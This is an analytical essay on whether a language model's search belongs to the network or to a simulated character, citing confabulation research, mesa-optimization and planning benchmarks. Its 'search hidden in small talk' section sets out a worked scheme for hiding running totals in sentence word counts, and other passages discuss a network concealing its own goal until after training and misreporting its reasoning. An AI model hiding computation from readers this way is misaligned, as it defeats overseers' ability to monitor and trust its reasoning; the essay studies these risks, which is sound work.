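*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that posed as a consumer survey in a shop. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

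Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation judge what would plausibly cause someone to make that choice, as an observer might, rather than looking inward and finding the cause. Lindsey and colleagues suspected something similar of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose account of how it added numbers seemed to come from explanations people had written.

Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered. They suggested that shoppers might be used to looking around, and so hold off on early items in favor of later ones. If that is right, the shoppers were quite like Mara. They did compare the stockings, but in a way that favored the last pair, and then misreported why they had picked it.

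In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

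Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when later reports of suspicion are counted. In the other cases, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman originally chosen wore none. This *choice blindness* resembles the result of the earlier experiment, in which a model usually wrote arguments for an option it had first rejected.

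The shoppers left out a real influence on their choice, while the participants in the second study explained a choice they hadn't made. Their original preference may have been real, and may even have come from careful comparison, so the second study mainly shows how easily people can produce a convincing reason without using any record of how they decided.

We still regard all these people as agents who make choices. Hubinger and colleagues treat human brains as mesa-optimizers, and they don't require people to describe their own reasoning correctly. So Mara's remark about the western end can't disqualify her by itself. If we deny that the search is hers, we need another reason.

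One possible reason is that a brain ordinarily serves one person. When a shopper's brain compares stockings, the comparison can hardly belong to anyone else, so it is hers whether or not she reports it correctly. The network, however, writes Mara, Otto, the innkeeper and the default assistant. Confabulation, the psychologists' term for sincere but false explanations, may therefore show that a search can belong to someone who misdescribes it without showing that the network's search belongs to Mara.

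But whether the search is Mara's doesn't seem to depend on how many characters the network can write. If someone used a copy of the network only to write Mara, it would still run S on the first street, with the same totals and result. If the search wasn't hers when the network could also write Otto, it is hard to see how never writing him could make it hers.

A more plausible reason the comparison belongs to the shopper is its connection to the rest of her. Her preferences guide it, its result moves her hand, and she can remember it later. Mara has versions of these connections. Her goal determines the score, the result determines where she goes in the story, and the transcript records the route she took. The default assistant has stronger ones, because training shapes many of its preferences and it can act outside a story, for instance by editing a user's files.

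A novelist and her character are a human example of two people sharing one brain. Suppose the novelist works out in her head the shortest route for a courier in her story. We would say that she did the sums and that the courier's goal determined which total she picked. We wouldn't say that the courier had compared anything outside the story, even if the novelist later forgot how she had found the route. This suggests that Mara's difficulty comes from having another system do her searching, as the novelist does the courier's, and has little to do with her false explanation.

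The comparison isn't perfect, since a novelist has a life and goals apart from her characters, and it is unclear whether a network does. If a network has neither, that is a reason to doubt that the goal is the network's, but it wouldn't mean that the character does the sums.

### Are simulated characters mesa-optimizers?

Few writers have asked directly whether a simulated character can be a mesa-optimizer, and those who have disagree. Bereska and Gavves connect the two ideas most closely, writing that mesa-optimization occurs when a model develops optimization processes that diverge from its training objective, "resulting in divergent goals for the simulacrum", meaning the simulated character.

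This differs from the 2019 definition in two ways. Under that definition, a mesa-optimizer can have the same objective it was trained on, so divergence is a possible problem but isn't required. Also, a goal that guides a search in the network doesn't automatically become the character's goal. For example, if the network always put C first, Mara might visit C first while complaining about it.

Bereska and Gavves also distinguish simulated agents from other things a network can simulate. A speech in favor of recycling presents a speaker who wants to persuade people, while a description of a quiet forest has no one in it with a goal. The distinction is useful, but it depends only on what the text presents. A network might write the speech without comparing any arguments, or search through many words to describe the sound of a stream in the forest.

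One view in forum discussions of the term "mesa-optimizer" is that a chatbot that reasons in writing is plausibly one already, and that people have overlooked this because they use the term only for systems with harmful goals. One reply was that characters are better described as subagents, because the right prompt can make a network drop one character and take up another, which suggests that the character runs on a more general mechanism for simulation. This reply fits the 2019 definition and relies on much the same reasoning as replacing Mara with Otto. But being able to swap characters doesn't show that the underlying mechanism has no goals, since the network that always puts C first can also write any courier we ask for.

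### Where a harmful goal could come from

The difference between the network and the character matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a company asks a network to write an honest courier, and the courier it writes steals parcels. The network may have written the wrong sort of character, perhaps because the prompt sounded like the start of a crime story. Or the network may have a goal of its own that the thefts serve. Researchers sometimes call the first case misalignment of the character and the second misalignment of the simulator.

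If the problem lies with the character, replacing the courier should remove it, and a clearer prompt may be enough. A new prompt is unlikely to help if the problem lies with the network, because any courier may then steal whenever theft serves the network's goal. Some writers find this second case more worrying because the network could predict text accurately throughout training and show its own goal only afterward, like the robot that went left twice.

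One objection is that misaligned characters aren't a separate problem, because nothing can go wrong if we specify the right character and the network writes it faithfully. On this view, a courier who steals must come from a bad specification or an unfaithful network. This may be a tidier way to classify the causes, but someone who sees a thief in the output still has to find out which cause was responsible. A sensible first step is to replace the courier and leave everything else unchanged.

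The two levels can also interact. Bereska and Gavves mention the *Waluigi effect*, named after a video game hero's villainous counterpart, in which training a network to show a desirable trait, such as helpfulness, is claimed to make it easier to bring out a character with the opposite trait. They take the idea from an online essay and give no measurements for it. If the claim is right, a network trained to write honest couriers could also become better at writing thieves. The goal of stealing would still belong to a character and would go away with the right prompt, but the network's training would have made that character easier to bring out.

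Bereska and Gavves also argue that fine-tuning with human feedback creates an agent on top of the original predictor. If they are right, swapping characters becomes harder to interpret. Suppose training has given the Assistant a strong dislike of waste, and the network then writes both Mara and Otto with slightly shorter routes than their stories call for. The preference for shorter routes appears with either courier, so by the earlier test it belongs to the network. But it began as a trait of one character, the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant's traits might carry over to other characters. To check whether the preference carried over or is the network's own goal, we would have to change the Assistant instead of the courier. If we weakened the Assistant's dislike of waste and Otto's routes became longer, the preference probably came from the Assistant.

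## When is neither the network nor the character the optimizer?

Asking whether a search belongs to the network or to Mara assumes that a search took place and that the network did all of it in its hidden states. Either assumption could be wrong.

Mara might claim to have gone over every route when the network only looked up BAC in its table. Barez and colleagues discuss answers that come from a *latent shortcut*, such as a memorized pattern, and regard the written reasoning in those cases as lossy rather than false, because it leaves out the shortcut. But Mara's reasoning is also false, because it describes a comparison that never took place.

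BAC is unlikely to be the shortest route by luck. If the network runs T or H, training selected that routine, so the training process is the optimizer, as the designer was for the bottle cap. But training rewarded the network for predicting text, not for short routes. It probably favored short routes because people who wrote about couriers favored them, and some of those people may have compared distances.

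In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought most networks were not optimizers. Developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it is generally more efficient to do the optimizing during training and produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They expected games such as chess to be different because so many positions are new, and guessed that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The look-ahead that researchers later found in Leela Chess Zero fits this guess.

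### Do language models plan by shortcuts?

Planning puzzles are a good way to look for shortcuts, because a program can check every answer. The model gets a list of possible actions, a starting position and a goal, and must write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The models in these experiments solved the problems directly, rather than writing characters who solve them.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small language model on 40,000 puzzles of ten kinds, such as stacking blocks. On new puzzles of the same kinds, 82.9% of its plans worked, but none worked on 500 puzzles of two unfamiliar kinds. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it mostly chose legal actions but went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Another version, trained on the same plans without their time stamps and brackets, solved 4% of block-stacking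 puzzles instead of 90%.

A general search shouldn't depend so much on punctuation. The model wasn't just recalling stored answers, since the puzzles it solved were new. It seems to have learned something more like H, a rule for each familiar kind of puzzle. Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested one small model on only two unfamiliar kinds, and that ten kinds may be too few to teach general planning.

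Much stronger models do better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new puzzles of eight kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, so these two relied more on the meanings of the words.

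Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it with those. On the four kinds it never recognized, it lost only seven puzzles in total. This is good evidence against a simple table like T, but much weaker against rules like H. When rearranging stacks of blocks, for instance, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This strategy always works and requires no comparison of plans. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, whereas Mara needs the shortest route.

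In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed models' answers to 1,040 questions and identified two planning abilities. Larger models and more written reasoning improved the first, judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but hardly improved the second, judging whether a situation is reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording which situations they had visited, which were dead ends and which they still had to explore. Seven of the eight models that could use the files were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning. So having somewhere to record a search doesn't mean that a model can carry one out. The largest models tested had 27 billion weights, so these results may not apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

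*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines how training examples affect whether a small network learns to tell if a path connects two points. It proves that a simplified network with L layers can do this when connected points are at most 3^L steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The network learns an exact procedure if most training examples are within that limit, but if too many are beyond it, the network learns to guess from how many links each point has.

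In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found that when such a network succeeds, each layer enlarges the set of points known to be reachable from each point, for all points at once. But networks had more trouble learning this for larger maps, and neither extra weights nor written reasoning solved the problem. A network can also avoid tracing paths. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor results on sets of separate chains. The suggested explanation is that points on a grid are easy to represent by something like coordinates, which already show which points connect. H relies on Mara's street being straight in much the same way.

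One model may also use different methods on similar tasks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, planned ahead on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. Gemma also improvised on a poem for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme. So even if a network searched while writing one story, it might not do so in the next.

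### Could enough shortcuts amount to a search?

Someone might reply that a large enough set of shortcuts is as good as a search. H already finds the shortest route on streets that never appeared in training, if there are stops on both sides of Mara. A network could add one rule each for hills, trams and closed bridges. Ten such features, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of street. Ten rules might handle most of these even if training included only a few dozen of them, and Mara would seem to be working out every new street for herself.

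Suppose the rules conflict, with the rule for hills sending Mara east and the rule for trams sending her west. The network could always follow the tram rule, but then it would still just be following rules and would sometimes choose the longer route. Or it could estimate the length of both routes and take the shorter one. That would be a search, and the rules would supply the routes to compare. The best chess programs also combine rules with search, using learned rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine.

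The reply is right that shortcuts could behave like a search on a wide range of streets, but they aren't necessarily a search. To tell the difference, we should look at streets where the shortcuts conflict.

### A search hidden in small talk

A search may also be real but too long for one forward pass. For example, a network might be so shallow that it can add only one leg to a route in each pass. To run S, it would have to write its running totals in the text, because nothing else it stores would be available to later passes.

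*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in abbreviations or a private code, and someone else who read the board might misunderstand it completely. The paper illustrates such a code with a program that computes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, working out each number from the earlier ones. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 before using it. A reader would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but the calculation would work just as well.

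Mara's network could use the number of words in her sentences as its code. For example, it might add up BAC this way while she gets ready to leave.

| Mara's sentence | Words | What the length records |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold again today." | 3 | Start to B |
| "My boots still leak where the heel split." | 8 | Adds 5, from B to A |
| "The baker has painted his door green, and his wife says she hates it." | 14 | Adds 6, from A to C |

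The network writes each sentence after the first by counting the words in the previous one, adding the length of the next leg, and ending the new sentence at that total. Doing this for all six routes takes 18 sentences and 210 words. The network then compares the lengths of the six sentences that complete a route. The one about the baker is the shortest, so the network sends Mara to B. She explains that she likes to start at the western end.

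If we add seven words about the baker's wife, BAC counts as 21, and Mara should take ABC, which counts as 18. If we replace the whole sentence with 14 words about the weather, she should still take BAC. The small talk records a result in its word count, unlike the rows of dots in the filler experiments, which gave the network room to compute but recorded no results.

Nobody has found a network doing this with a character's chatter, and it may be unlikely to develop by itself. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may encourage networks to use words with their usual meanings, because using a code takes extra computation. However, they cite several studies in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately.

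### Is the transcript internal?

No single forward pass produces BAC from the map without using what earlier passes wrote. Since the 2019 definition requires an optimizer to search internally, we have to decide whether the transcript is part of the system.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. They say that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, we should do the same when it happens outside. They also think it matters that he always has the notebook,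 can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

The main objection, which Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make, is that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a proof, but the pencil doesn't do any mathematics. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them.

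The point about meaning matters less here, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a search to be a kind of thinking. But the pencil example is a good reason not to count everything the network uses as part of the optimizer. The network also reads the positions of the three stops in the transcript, and we wouldn't count those, since they only define the problem. The sentences about boots and bakers are different because the network wrote them as it worked, and each new total depends on the one before.

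Hubinger and colleagues give a further reason to count the transcript as part of the optimizer. They expected networks that can save and recall intermediate results to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because such networks have more time to finish a computation. One of their examples is a recurrent network, which passes hidden states from one step to the next. So they seem to allow for a search that takes many steps, and Mara's sentences carry results between steps as those hidden states do. There is also a stronger case for including the transcript than the notebook because, as Levy and colleagues point out, people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, but a language model has nothing else to carry its work forward.

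It therefore seems reasonable to call the whole loop (the network, the transcript and the program that adds each token) an optimizer. It is a learned optimizer, because training produced everything in it except the simple rule for adding tokens. If "the network" includes all of its forward passes, we can say the network is the optimizer and the transcript is its memory. But the network during a single pass isn't the optimizer, because one pass performs only part of the search, such as an addition or a comparison of six numbers.

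Mara still isn't the optimizer, even though her words encode the totals, because in the story she is talking about her boots. The text also wouldn't be enough without this particular network. Another network given the transcript just before Mara chose couldn't recover the totals and would have to start again. If she had written them as a plain list, it could easily finish the job.

Neither the network nor the character is the optimizer when a separate program runs the search. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes systems in which an outside program tracks partial solutions and decides which to develop next. The program uses the language model only to suggest next steps and perhaps to estimate how promising they are. If such a program compared Mara's routes, the system as a whole would be an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer, because people, rather than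 training, produced the search.

### Choosing which courier to write

A search might also select the character while some other routine determines the route. Suppose a company rewards its network for keeping people reading. A routing mechanism like the one described earlier might then choose Otto over Mara because his long walks take him past more of the town, though neither courier cares about readers.

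Such a mechanism could work without search, using a fixed rule that brings in Otto whenever a reader's replies get short, just as a mention of the Olympics could trigger a switch from Alice to Bob. Training would have selected the rule, so the optimizer would again be the training process. Or the company might generate a hundred stories and select the one that people read longest for publication, in which case the selection would be the company's.

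A rule is harder to classify if it keeps a courier while the reader seems interested and otherwise tries another. It can find an engaging courier by trial and error without ever comparing two. If the network represents the reader's interest and uses it to decide whether to keep a courier, this is a simple search over couriers, carried out across the conversation. If the network only reacts to short replies, the rule is closer to H.

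The clearest case of search would be a network that estimates how long the reader would keep reading about each courier. Say the estimates are 4 minutes for Mara, 9 for Otto and 6 for a third courier. The network picks the highest estimate and writes Otto. This makes it a mesa-optimizer with the reader's time as its objective, even if it looks up Otto's route in a table. If we raised Mara's estimate to 10, the network should write her instead, and the route on the first street should change from CBA to BAC even though the couriers' goals and the routes' lengths stay the same.

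The same test applies to the view that the story itself has a direction. If Mara gets home before dark only because stories like hers usually end that way, nothing has compared the possible endings. The network is searching if it scores several endings and chooses a courier who will bring about the best one. Marks and colleagues consider it ambiguous whether routers and narratives have agency. They also expect a router to be much simpler than the characters it selects, with a goal that is easy to predict from the training that produced it. Here, we would look first at the company's reward for keeping people reading.
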